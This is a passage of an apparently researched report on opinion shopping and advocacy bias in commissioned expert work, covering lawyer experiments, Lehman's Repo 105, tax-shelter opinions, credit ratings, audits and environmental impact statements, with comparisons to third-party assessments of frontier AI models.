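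In the first lawyer experiment, the man's own lawyers attributed 69% of his good acts to his true self, while the company's lawyers attributed 49%. For his bad acts, the figures were 47% and 64%. At that point, the lawyers had only written a few sentences about what they would find fulfilling in the job and had not yet argued anything.

In the other lawyer experiment, participants could enter a draw for $200 if they correctly guessed whether the man had stolen the secrets. They still leaned towards their own side, but about 40% less on the paper's rating scale. Part of that drop may be due to other changes between the two experiments, such as a fuller account of the law. Judging whether someone is a good person at heart is also very different from judging a technical risk, and leaves much more room for sympathy. Across the ten experiments, though, beliefs about guilt and punishment shifted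 as well as beliefs about character.

### How people come to believe their own side

The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence selectively without noticing. Someone who works for the seller of a company starts by looking for reasons why it might be valuable. When they later try to estimate its value fairly, those reasons come to mind more easily than the reasons against, so even an honest estimate is skewed upwards. Moore and colleagues add that people dislike feeling like hypocrites, so they may adjust their beliefs to match what they have already said in public.

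In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2013) favour a related explanation based on coherence. People find it hard to keep the conflicting evidence of a difficult case in mind. As they begin to favour one conclusion, they give more weight to the facts that fit it and less to the facts that don't, until the evidence seems consistent. Being given a side makes them favour that side's conclusion from the start. In the paper's experiment, people who had played prosecutor or defence counsel remained biased when they later predicted the court's ruling, even though the role was over and they expected substantial pay for accuracy.

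If this is right, the bias should show up in the choice of evidence as well as in the conclusion. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) tested for this by asking 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge, on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court, whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. The participants also listed the facts that had mattered most to them. The researchers scored each fact as −1 if it helped the defence, 0 if it was neutral and +1 if it helped the alleged victim's side, then averaged each participant's scores.

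People working for the defence stressed different evidence from people working for the other side, scoring 0.19 lower on that measure, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The credibility ratings also differed in the expected direction, but not significantly. That may be because German experts must try to rule out every innocent explanation before they call an allegation credible, and ratings were low in all three groups. Half the participants used a structured method in which they marked each fact as consistent or inconsistent with three competing explanations, but this had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence.

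Otzipka and Volbert also review earlier experiments on child witnesses, which had mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues induced the bias with letters from the prosecution or the defence, but Arbiyah and colleagues failed to do so with the same letters. McAuliff and Arter found the effect mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. This fits the mechanism, since evidence is harder to weigh selectively when nearly all of it points one way. Assessments of frontier AI models have few settled standards, so their evidence will often be ambiguous.

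### What the experiments leave out

Most of the experiments used short tasks with low stakes. The students in Spamann's class lost nothing by predicting wrongly, while a lawyer who keeps promising victories and then losing may lose clients. Real auditors have colleagues who review their work and can be sued for negligence. These pressures could make professionals more careful than the experiments suggest. But real clients also exert much more pressure than a line in a questionnaire or a stranger's 15-minute talk. They may pay an assessor for years and dispute unwelcome findings. The effect in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

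The order of events matters too. Spamann's students argued first and predicted afterwards, whereas a practising lawyer usually has to advise a client before arguing the case. People who study a case neutrally before they learn their side might keep some of their neutrality. An assessor who writes down a view of the test results before talking to the developer might also stay more neutral, although none of these experiments tested that.

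Several experiments also gave participants a one-sided briefing along with their role. In the German study, for example, each participant's letter presented the case of the side that hired them, so participants had different information as well as different employers. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the role from that of the briefing, but it is realistic, since clients nearly always brief the experts they hire.

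Evidence from working lawyers suggests the same but is not conclusive. UC Irvine reported on a survey of 481 US lawyers with cases heading for trial, in which 44% of the outcomes fell short of the lawyer's own minimum goal. This shows overconfidence only if the lawyers had put their chance of success above 56%. The lawyers had also chosen their clients, so any overconfidence may not have come from being hired.

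For commissioned assessments, I would put the most weight on the forensic and auditor experiments, because their participants were professionals whose job was to be neutral. Coming to believe the client's case is close to what an advocate is hired to do. The forensic experiment is also the only one in which experts thought they were doing real work. However, it is a single study and hard to repeat. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that forensic psychologists would probably never believe his team again.

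### Lehman Brothers and the English opinion

Experiments can show that experts shift towards the side that hires them, but not how clients choose experts. The only evidence of that is in case records, and some of the fullest concern lawyers' opinions.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, used a transaction called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller. In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat this as a loan, so both the bonds and the debt stay on the balance sheet. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash and booked the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the bonds back. Its published accounts showed only the reduced debt on the last day of the quarter. Anton Valukas, the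 examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that this had removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported net leverage of 12.1 instead of 13.9.

To book a sale, Lehman needed to show that the bonds would be beyond the reach of its creditors if it went bankrupt, which lawyers certify in a "true sale" opinion. Valukas found that Lehman could not get one from any US law firm under US law. The London firm Linklaters provided one under English law for Lehman's European subsidiary. Lehman's US businesses then moved bonds to that subsidiary to route the deals through London.

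Linklaters may well have been right to call the deal a sale, because under the English-law contract the other party owed Lehman equivalent bonds rather than the same ones. The firm pointed out that Valukas had not criticised its opinion, and said it knew of no reason to criticise it. But the opinion didn't cover US law or whether the published accounts gave a fair picture. Lehman got a favourable answer by changing the question, so this is a case of scope control as much as opinion shopping.

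Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, told Congress in 2010 that he did not recall hearing about Repo 105 while he ran the bank. The bank's auditor, Ernst & Young, maintained that the accounts followed the accounting rules. Valukas's main complaint, which did not depend on whether Ernst & Young was right, was that Lehman had told investors nothing about the transactions, so readers of its accounts could not see how temporary the reduction in debt was.

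### Opinions sold with tax shelters

Around the time Lehman adopted Repo 105, wealthy Americans were buying tax shelters that came with legal opinions. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the trade in *The Role of Professional Firms in the U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2005). An accounting firm would design a scheme that produced large paper losses, which the buyer could set against real income. The buyer also received a letter stating that the scheme would "more likely than not" survive a challenge by the tax authorities. The letter was valuable even if it was wrong, because a taxpayer who had relied on professional advice in good faith could often avoid penalties.

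The accounting firm KPMG sold one such scheme, called BLIPS, to 186 people. Some of its own tax specialists doubted that the scheme deserved a "more likely than not" opinion, but KPMG went ahead. Buyers could get a supporting letter from the law firm Brown & Wood, later part of Sidley Austin, which issued hundreds of nearly identical letters for shelters of this kind. The lawyers assumed, among other things, that the buyer had studied the investment and expected a reasonable chance of profit before tax. If that was false, the conclusion could be worthless even if the legal reasoning was sound.

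The seller had already found a law firm that would support the product, so most buyers didn't shop among lawyers for these opinions. A firm that earns a fee on every sale has a strong reason to give the opinion the seller wants. KPMG told the Senate in 2003 that its strategies had been consistent with the law at the time, but in 2005 it admitted to criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. A jury later found the Brown & Wood partner behind many of the opinion letters guilty of tax evasion. Buyers said they had trusted eminent firms, and many sued those firms.

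### The Libya advice

Governments can shop for legal opinions among their own lawyers. In March 2011 President Obama ordered air strikes on Libya without a vote in Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end US involvement in "hostilities" that Congress has not approved. As the deadline passed in May, the administration had to decide whether the US role, by then mostly support for allies with some drone strikes, still counted as hostilities.

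The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally settles such questions for the executive branch. A president can overrule it, but rarely does. That June, Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* that the office's acting head, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, thought the campaign amounted to hostilities. The White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, thought it didn't. The president accepted their view, and the operation continued.

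The White House replied that the different views had been fully discussed, and that lawyers could be expected to disagree about how an old statute applied to a new kind of conflict. Koh defended his reading before a Senate committee, arguing that the law doesn't define "hostilities" and that the mission, the danger to US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited.

Whether this was opinion shopping depends on why the president preferred Koh's argument, which can't be determined from the public record. He may have found it more persuasive. Nobody hired Koh for the occasion, and he had spent much of his academic career arguing for limits on presidential war-making. His change of emphasis could be read as advocacy bias or as a sign that the argument was strong enough to convince a sceptic. The Office of Legal Counsel had also supported the president in April, when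 it published an opinion that he had the constitutional authority to begin the strikes. The public learned of its later doubts from a newspaper.

### Keeping an unwelcome report private

Legal privilege often lets a client keep a lawyer's or expert's doubts secret. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice, and can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer give it. A separate rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. Someone preparing for trial can therefore consult five experts, call the most helpful one as a witness, and usually keep the other four opinions from the opponent.

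Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a data breach by telling its lawyer about it. A client that defends itself in court by citing a lawyer's advice normally has to reveal its other advice on the same subject. Publishing a favourable opinion outside court is less likely to have this effect. In 1987 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the socialite Claus von Bülow, that publishing some of a lawyer's conversations in a book did not entitle his opponents to see the unpublished ones.

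*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines how legal privilege affects technical investigations, drawing on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. When hackers break into a company, its outside lawyers often hire the investigators so that the company can claim privilege over their findings. The lawyers may then tell the investigators to leave out recommendations, restrict who in the company can see the findings, or ask for no written report at all. As a result, the company learns less about how to prevent another attack.

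Companies have an understandable reason for doing this. A frank report on a security failure is very useful to customers suing over it, and a company might not commission a report it expected to hand over. The protection isn't certain. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers' lawyers an investigator's report on its data breach, partly because the bank already had a contract with the investigator for similar work and had shared the report widely. Rulings like this encourage lawyers to put even less in writing.

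An AI developer could use the same arrangement. If its law firm commissioned three assessments of a model in preparation for a lawsuit, the developer could publish one and try to keep the other two private. Those two might stay secret even after a court case had begun, which is when outsiders usually learn about such documents.

### How common is opinion shopping?

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often companies shop for opinions. Each case became public through an unusual event, whether a bankruptcy, a Senate investigation with the power to demand documents, or a leak. A company that shops for an opinion and then has no disaster will probably never attract an investigator, so a count of known cases would miss most of the successful ones. The known cases are also likely to be worse than average, because investigators look hardest where a lot of money has disappeared.

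The number of refusals is just as hard to find. A lawyer who dislikes a proposal may say so in a phone call, and the client may then drop the idea, improve it or call another firm. Only the last could be opinion shopping. To measure how often clients shop, a researcher would need a list of every adviser they consulted, including those who said no, and an independent way to tell which advice was right. For legal opinions, privilege keeps most of that list confidential. Credit ratings and company audits are much easier to study because thousands are public and researchers can compare them with later defaults and restated accounts.

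## What happened when companies paid for their own credit ratings and audits?

Credit ratings run from AAA, the safest grade, down to D for borrowers that have already defaulted. The scale has about twenty steps, called notches, and bonds at BBB− or above count as "investment grade". A higher rating lowers the interest the issuer has to pay. It can also benefit the buyer, because regulators let insurers and banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. An issuer or buyer who pays for a rating may therefore want a high one more than an accurate one.

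### How agencies make and sell a rating

Analysts rate an ordinary company's bond by studying the company's assets, debts and repayment record. Until the 1970s, investors paid for these ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that this worked only if investors didn't pass the ratings on, and that the agencies began charging bond issuers at about the time photocopying became cheap. By 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the two largest agencies alongside Moody's, charged companies up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed on most deals, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

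Bargaining plays a larger part in structured products such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on it in layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and reach the top tranche only after every tranche below it has lost everything. The 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) describes how agencies rated these deals. The bank arranging a CDO could run the agency's software for free, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. It then discussed the assumptions with the agency's analysts. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

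### Two agencies that switched at different times

Moody's started charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during that time, then rose to match them once S&P charged issuers too. A general improvement in the economy can't explain the rise, because it would have lifted Moody's ratings as well.

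The rise was small, about 20% of a rating category according to Jiang and colleagues' earlier summary, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011). That is equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings seem to have become slightly biased when issuers began to pay, though Skreta and Veldkamp were right that there was no obvious bias.

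The main rival explanation is that S&P learned more about the companies. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them. However, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, and better information alone would not obviously produce that pattern. S&P may also have been too harsh before 1974. That is harder to rule out, because the comparison measures how generous the two agencies were but not how accurate.

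### Agencies that investors pay

Default records give a more direct test of accuracy. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after the researchers allowed for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also had a better accuracy ratio, a measure that is high if the companies that default are mostly those the agency had ranked as riskiest.

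Rapid Ratings may have had a better method, and a comparison with one agency on each side can't separate the effect of payment from other differences between the two firms. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither arrangement gave stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, the third-largest agency, was more lenient and no more accurate.

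Investors don't always want strict ratings either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. An insurer that buys such a bond earns the extra interest, and a higher rating lets it hold less capital against the risk. Fazeli suggests that an agency can therefore cater to investors as well as issuers.

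### Adjustments to the agency's own model

The studies discussed so far compare agencies with each other. Griffin and Tang compared one agency's ratings with the output of its own model for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The model calculated how much of each CDO could be rated AAA, and analysts could then adjust that share. They raised it 84% of the time, and the average adjustment gave an AAA rating to another 12.1% of the CDO.

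The agency made the largest adjustments to deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the fifth of deals with the smallest shares, the model's figure averaged 42.6%, but the agency gave AAA ratings to 69.4%. The lower-rated debt protecting AAA investors from losses therefore shrank from about 57% of the deal to about 31%. In the fifth with the largest shares under the model, the average adjustment was close to zero.

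Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections, which analysts might have considered but the model left out, could not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also later had more downgrades. If the adjustments had been good, the AAA tranches of those deals should have been no riskier than any others.

The agency also seems to have applied a looser standard than the one it reported. Of the AAA-rated CDOs sold before April 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's stated limit on the probability of default for that grade. Most met only the limit for AA. From about the start of April 2007, most new deals met the AAA standard exactly.

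None of this shows why the analysts made their adjustments. The SEC examined over two million emails, but the evidence of misconduct was mostly limited to a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The adjustments themselves don't reveal a motive, because analysts who wanted to please a bank would have made similar ones to analysts who had come to share its optimism.

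### Better ratings for larger clients

If agencies cater to their clients, the most valuable clients should get the best treatment. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on 672 deals, most of them European, from 1999 to 2011. They measured how much rating business each issuer did with each agency. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more rating business than it gave Fitch. Because the same issuer used several agencies to different extents, they could separate the effect of the business relationship from the issuer's general quality.

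They also controlled for the risk of the underlying loans and for protections such as cash reserves. To compare ratings across deals, they converted each grade into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for it. When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation higher, the extra interest implied by the agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the average. All three large agencies favoured important clients, and the effect was greater for deals with many tranches and during the 2004 to 2006 boom.

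Issuers may also send more work to agencies that already rate them well. The good ratings would then cause the close relationship, which would be opinion shopping rather than catering. But there is some evidence that commercial concerns reached the people who set the standards. The US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P cited a 2004 memorandum that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria.

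Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. If shopping were the whole problem, the opposite should have happened, because the issuer of a tranche with one rating may have rejected an unfavourable second opinion. Agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, which suggests they softened their standards to keep business.

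Shopping is easier to see in ordinary corporate bonds. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Mathias Kronlund estimated how favourably each agency viewed each company compared with the other agencies. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from the agencies that viewed the company most favourably, especially if the bond had just one rating. Issuers also often delayed worse ratings until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default, so the favourable agencies' higher ratings did not simply reflect better information.

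### Does more competition help?

A lenient agency might lose investors' trust to a stricter competitor. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea by studying Fitch, whose share of ratings in a typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn compare industries.

As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings explained less of the difference in yields between bonds and predicted default less well. In one of the paper's calculations, when Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

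Shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds even when the issuer refused to pay. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but could not remove the other two. Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable, since an agency that expects to lose future business anyway has less reason to protect it.

Fitch didn't enter industries at random, though, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were rising for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt, but they couldn't check every other explanation. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used different controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Competition may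 also have different effects in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative after S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. Adding agencies therefore doesn't reliably improve ratings, but the evidence that it makes them worse is weaker than it first appeared.

### Why ordinary bonds did better than complex products

Ordinary corporate ratings remained useful when issuers paid for them, but ratings of structured products were much less reliable. According to Becker and Milbourn, Covitz and Harrison studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed the conflict of interest. Treasury & Risk (2011) described a study of 30 years of Moody's data in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages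 and other loans.

That gap doesn't measure bias, because the fall in US house prices hit thousands of mortgage products at once, and an honest agency that failed to foresee it would also have had a terrible record. The better evidence of bias is that the agencies favoured larger clients and that the deals with the most generous adjustments performed worst.

Ratings of structured products were easier to inflate than corporate ratings, for several reasons. An agency can rate a listed company from its public accounts, with or without its cooperation, but the issuer of a structured product can prevent a rating by withholding information. The market also had few issuers, who used the same agencies repeatedly and could take a lot of business elsewhere. Structured products were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of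 interest*. The products were also so complex that an outsider would struggle to show that a particular rating was too high.

Feedback was slow for both kinds of debt. A corporate bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, so a rating agency can be wrong for a long time before anyone knows. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, whose short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. More competition among those analysts seems to improve their work.

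### Private ratings since 2018

Regulators are now worried about private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. US life insurers use these ratings for private credit, meaning loans and bonds that don't trade on a public market. According to Institutional Investor, the insurers' privately rated holdings have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, or 12% of their bond portfolios. The magazine also cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that smaller agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies stayed at about 1,000.

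In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller rating agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings (quoted in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state insurance regulators, had already checked for such inflation by examining 109 securities that its own staff had rated and that later received a private rating (The Royal Gazette). The private ratings averaged 3.01 notches higher than the staff's at small agencies and 1.9 notches higher at large ones. In 17 cases, the NAIC staff had rated the security below investment grade and the private agency rated it investment grade (The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*).

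After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the study, citing limited data and the danger of misinterpretation, according to CeFPro Connect. The sample was a poor guide to private ratings in general, because an insurer has little reason to seek a private rating for a security that the NAIC's staff have already rated generously. The 109 securities therefore probably overrepresent the ones with the most to gain from a second opinion.

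In June 2026, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer credit losses as publicly rated ones with similar grades. Private Equity Wire reported that this amounts to a difference of two to three rating notches. It also reported a reply from KBRA, a rating agency that sells private ratings, which said the study's main conclusions rested on assumptions that went beyond its data.

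*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper released in September by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates the risk of default from the difficulty of selling a bond. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar features. Investors demand more interest for bonds that are hard to sell, which ratings aren't meant to measure. If default risk explained the whole gap, it would imply that the private ratings were inflated by about three notches.

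Drexler and Polacek therefore looked at defaults between 2021 and 2025. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable publicly rated ones, equivalent to about one rating notch. Among higher-rated bonds, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. Only 64 privately rated issues defaulted, so these estimates are rough.

The buyers do not seem to have been fooled. Once the researchers took the interest rate into account, knowing that a rating was private barely helped predict default. The insurers had demanded extra interest for the extra risk, while their regulators set capital requirements as if that risk didn't exist. The investors themselves paid for these ratings. Insurers that stood to lose most from a proposed change in capital rules in 2017 also increased their use of private ratings the most, which would be odd if the only purpose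 were to keep business information confidential.

The NAIC voted in August 2024 to let its staff challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. The power was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* says it was delayed. In September 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that the NAIC was planning new checks on ratings and valuations.

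### Estimating the audit opinion that nobody gave

Companies also pay for their own audits, but researchers took longer to agree that companies could get better opinions by switching auditors. In several American studies, researchers compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

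Comparing audit opinions from before and after companies change auditors can hide the effect of the change. Suppose 100 struggling companies switch. The old auditors gave 40 of them unfavourable opinions last year, and the new auditors also give 40 this year, so switching appears to have had no effect. But if the companies' finances have worsened, the old auditors might have given 60 unfavourable opinions this year. In that case, switching saved 20 companies from an unfavourable opinion.

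Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated how likely each British company in his sample was to receive an unfavourable audit opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. The sample included both companies that had switched and companies that had not. If companies shop successfully, they should tend to switch when the new auditor is less likely to give an unfavourable opinion, and stay when the old one is. Lennox found this pattern. When he left out the companies that kept their auditors, the effect disappeared, as it had in the earlier studies.

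Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the method to US companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, even though US companies, unlike British ones, had to promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

These dismissals also came later in the reporting period than others. Lennox suggests that companies may wait until they can better predict what the old auditor will say, may need longer to find a compliant replacement, or may want the new auditor to have less time to find problems. Audit committees, the directors who are supposed to oversee the auditor, were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal that looked like shopping. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave.

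The method is much better than comparing opinions before and after a switch, but it can't identify any particular company's motive. Its results also depend on the model. Suppose a company happens to change auditors just as a large new contract is about to rescue it. If the researcher's data didn't include the contract, the new auditor's clean opinion would look like successful shopping. Even a correct estimate shows only that the new auditor was more lenient, and the old one may have been too strict.

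Some companies appear to switch for good reasons. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes a study in which companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm got better opinions on whether they could stay in business, but the researchers thought that most were looking for an office with relevant expertise. Findings also vary by country. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used Lennox's method and found that Spanish companies successfully shopped between audit firms but not between partners at the same firm. An earlier study had found successful shopping between partners in China.

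### Which of these conditions apply to AI assessment?

Ratings were most inflated for complex products, and assessments of frontier AI models are at least as complex. Griffin and Tang could show that a rating agency wasn't meeting its own standard for AAA because that standard was numerical. AI assessors usually have no numerical standard for deciding that a model gives a novice no "meaningful help", so their conclusions are harder to check.

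Large repeat clients are also likely to be a problem in AI risk assessment. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and many assessors are small, so losing one developer could hurt an assessor far more than losing one bank hurt Moody's. Assessors that take no fee face similar pressure because they depend on developers for access to their models.

People can quickly find out whether a claim about a model's filters is accurate, but checking a claim about rare catastrophes could take as long as checking a credit rating on a twenty-year bond.

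In private credit, a favourable rating also earns its buyer lighter regulation. If governments start letting developers release models based on a commissioned assessment, developers will have a similar reason to look for a lenient assessor. Customers or insurers who pay for the assessment might also want a lenient assessor, if that lets them use a model the rules would otherwise prohibit them from using.

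Moody's and S&P could rate a company's bonds without its permission because its accounts were public. Similarly, anyone can test an AI model after release, but only the version that customers get. Before release, and for versions without safeguards, an assessor can see only what the client provides, as was the case for agencies rating CDOs.

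## Are environmental impact statements biased towards the developers who pay for them?

In an environmental impact statement, experts predict how a proposed project, such as a mine, dam or motorway, would affect its surroundings. The United States introduced these statements in 1970 with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and many countries copied the idea. Like AI risk assessments, and unlike credit ratings, impact statements deal with risks that fall mostly on outsiders. Investors who distrust a rating can demand more interest, but the neighbours of a badly assessed mine can't protect themselves that way.

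Whoever writes a statement decides how large an area and how long a period to study, predicts the project's effects, and proposes ways to reduce the harm (mitigation). They then judge whether any remaining effect is "significant". A public authority reads the statement and decides whether the project can go ahead. In the United States, an agency that has properly described the harm can still approve the project.

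### Who writes the statement?

Sometimes a public agency's own staff write the statement. No private developer pays them, but the agency may itself be the developer. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, writes statements about dams it plans to build.

An agency can also choose a contractor and supervise the work. A private company that has applied for a permit often pays the contractor, but it doesn't choose the contractor.

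In much of the world, developers hire the consultants who write their environmental impact statements, so these are commissioned assessments, like those in AI. In *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, an interview the University of British Columbia published with two of its researchers, Kai Chan says most Canadian assessments work this way. His colleague Jackie Lerner says the government's conclusions typically match those in the consultant's report.

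Only environmental impact statements written by applicants' consultants can show directly whether a company gets a more favorable assessment by hiring the assessor. Much of the research covers other kinds of statement or doesn't distinguish between the kinds.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

One way to look for bias is to check the predictions after a project is finished. Paul Culhane published a detailed American audit of this kind in 1987. His team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 federal statements on projects that included dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number. The team then gathered records and interviewed 120 people to check 239 impacts.

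Only 15 impacts flatly contradicted the forecast. In one case, the US housing department had written that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a firing range near a planned suburb in Virginia. In 1983, a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and yards there. But only 65 impacts, or 27%, were clearly close to the forecast, and another 64 matched a forecast so vague that it could hardly have been wrong. One such forecast, in Minnesota, was that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for a new development's children, which would have been true whether enrolment fell or almost doubled.

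If the writers had favoured the projects, the harms should have been worse than forecast and the benefits smaller. The results are mixed. Physical and biological effects exceeded the forecast in two cases and fell short of it in eight, although these counts don't separate harmful effects from beneficial ones. But four of the five impacts that the writers had badly understated were harmful. In one of the five, the Corps had flatly denied a prediction by the Environmental Protection Agency that turned out to be right.

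Economic effects were smaller than forecast, or undetectable, in 20 of 65 cases, and larger in 5. This could mean that agencies oversell their projects, but bad luck can produce the same result. For example, the Corps justified deepening a harbour channel in Massachusetts by predicting that larger tankers would use it. Fewer came, because the power station that had received most of them closed.

Federal agencies were responsible for all 29 statements, so even clear bias would mainly show that agencies favour projects they sponsor or support. In Britain, developers normally submit the statements. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The researchers could test 488 of them (56%) and rated 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. That rate seems good for statements by developers, but it leaves out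 the 377 predictions that couldn't be tested. The British and American researchers used different rating scales, so their results can't show whether developers or agencies predict better.

R.C. Buckley's 1991 audit in Australia was less favourable. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports second-hand that Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. Accuracy here means how close the predicted amounts came to the measured ones, not the share of predictions that were right. Buckley put the average at 44%, with 33% where the impact was worse than predicted and 53% where it was no worse, so the optimistic predictions missed by more. This could reflect bias, but accidents and equipment failures can also make pollution much worse than planned, while few surprises make it much better.

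All these audits depend on someone having measured what happened, and often no one has. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, says there is little or no information on how accurate US predictions have been.

### When is harm "significant"?

An expert can predict a harm accurately and still reach a favourable conclusion by calling it insignificant. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten assessments from British Columbia, including the one for the proposed Northern Gateway oil pipeline. The assessors used numerical thresholds for less than 10% of the things they evaluated, such as air or water quality. Whenever they predicted that a project would exceed a threshold,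 they judged the effect not significant. Their reasons included that the effect was small in area or duration, that the threshold was already exceeded without the project, that the model was uncertain, and that a looser threshold was more suitable.

Some of these reasons can be sound. Suppose a river already contains 12 units of a pollutant, the limit is 10, and a mine would add 0.1. An honest expert might call the addition insignificant, although the experts for the next twenty mines could say the same. Uncertainty is a weaker reason, because the true effect may be worse than the model predicts. The experts also sided with the developer in every case, which is suspicious because honest experts would probably decide some borderline cases against their client.

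Hegmann (2019) challenged these findings in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, a critique with the same main title as the study. According to the researchers, Hegmann accused them of defaming practitioners and ignoring how complex the judgements are. They replied that the conflict of interest was a fault of the institutions, not of corrupt individuals, and that complexity could not explain why every exceedance got the same verdict. They also found that regulators' final decisions on significance matched the developers' reports 93–95% of the time. The regulators had no financial tie to the developers but relied on their analysis. They may also have agreed because the reports were right.

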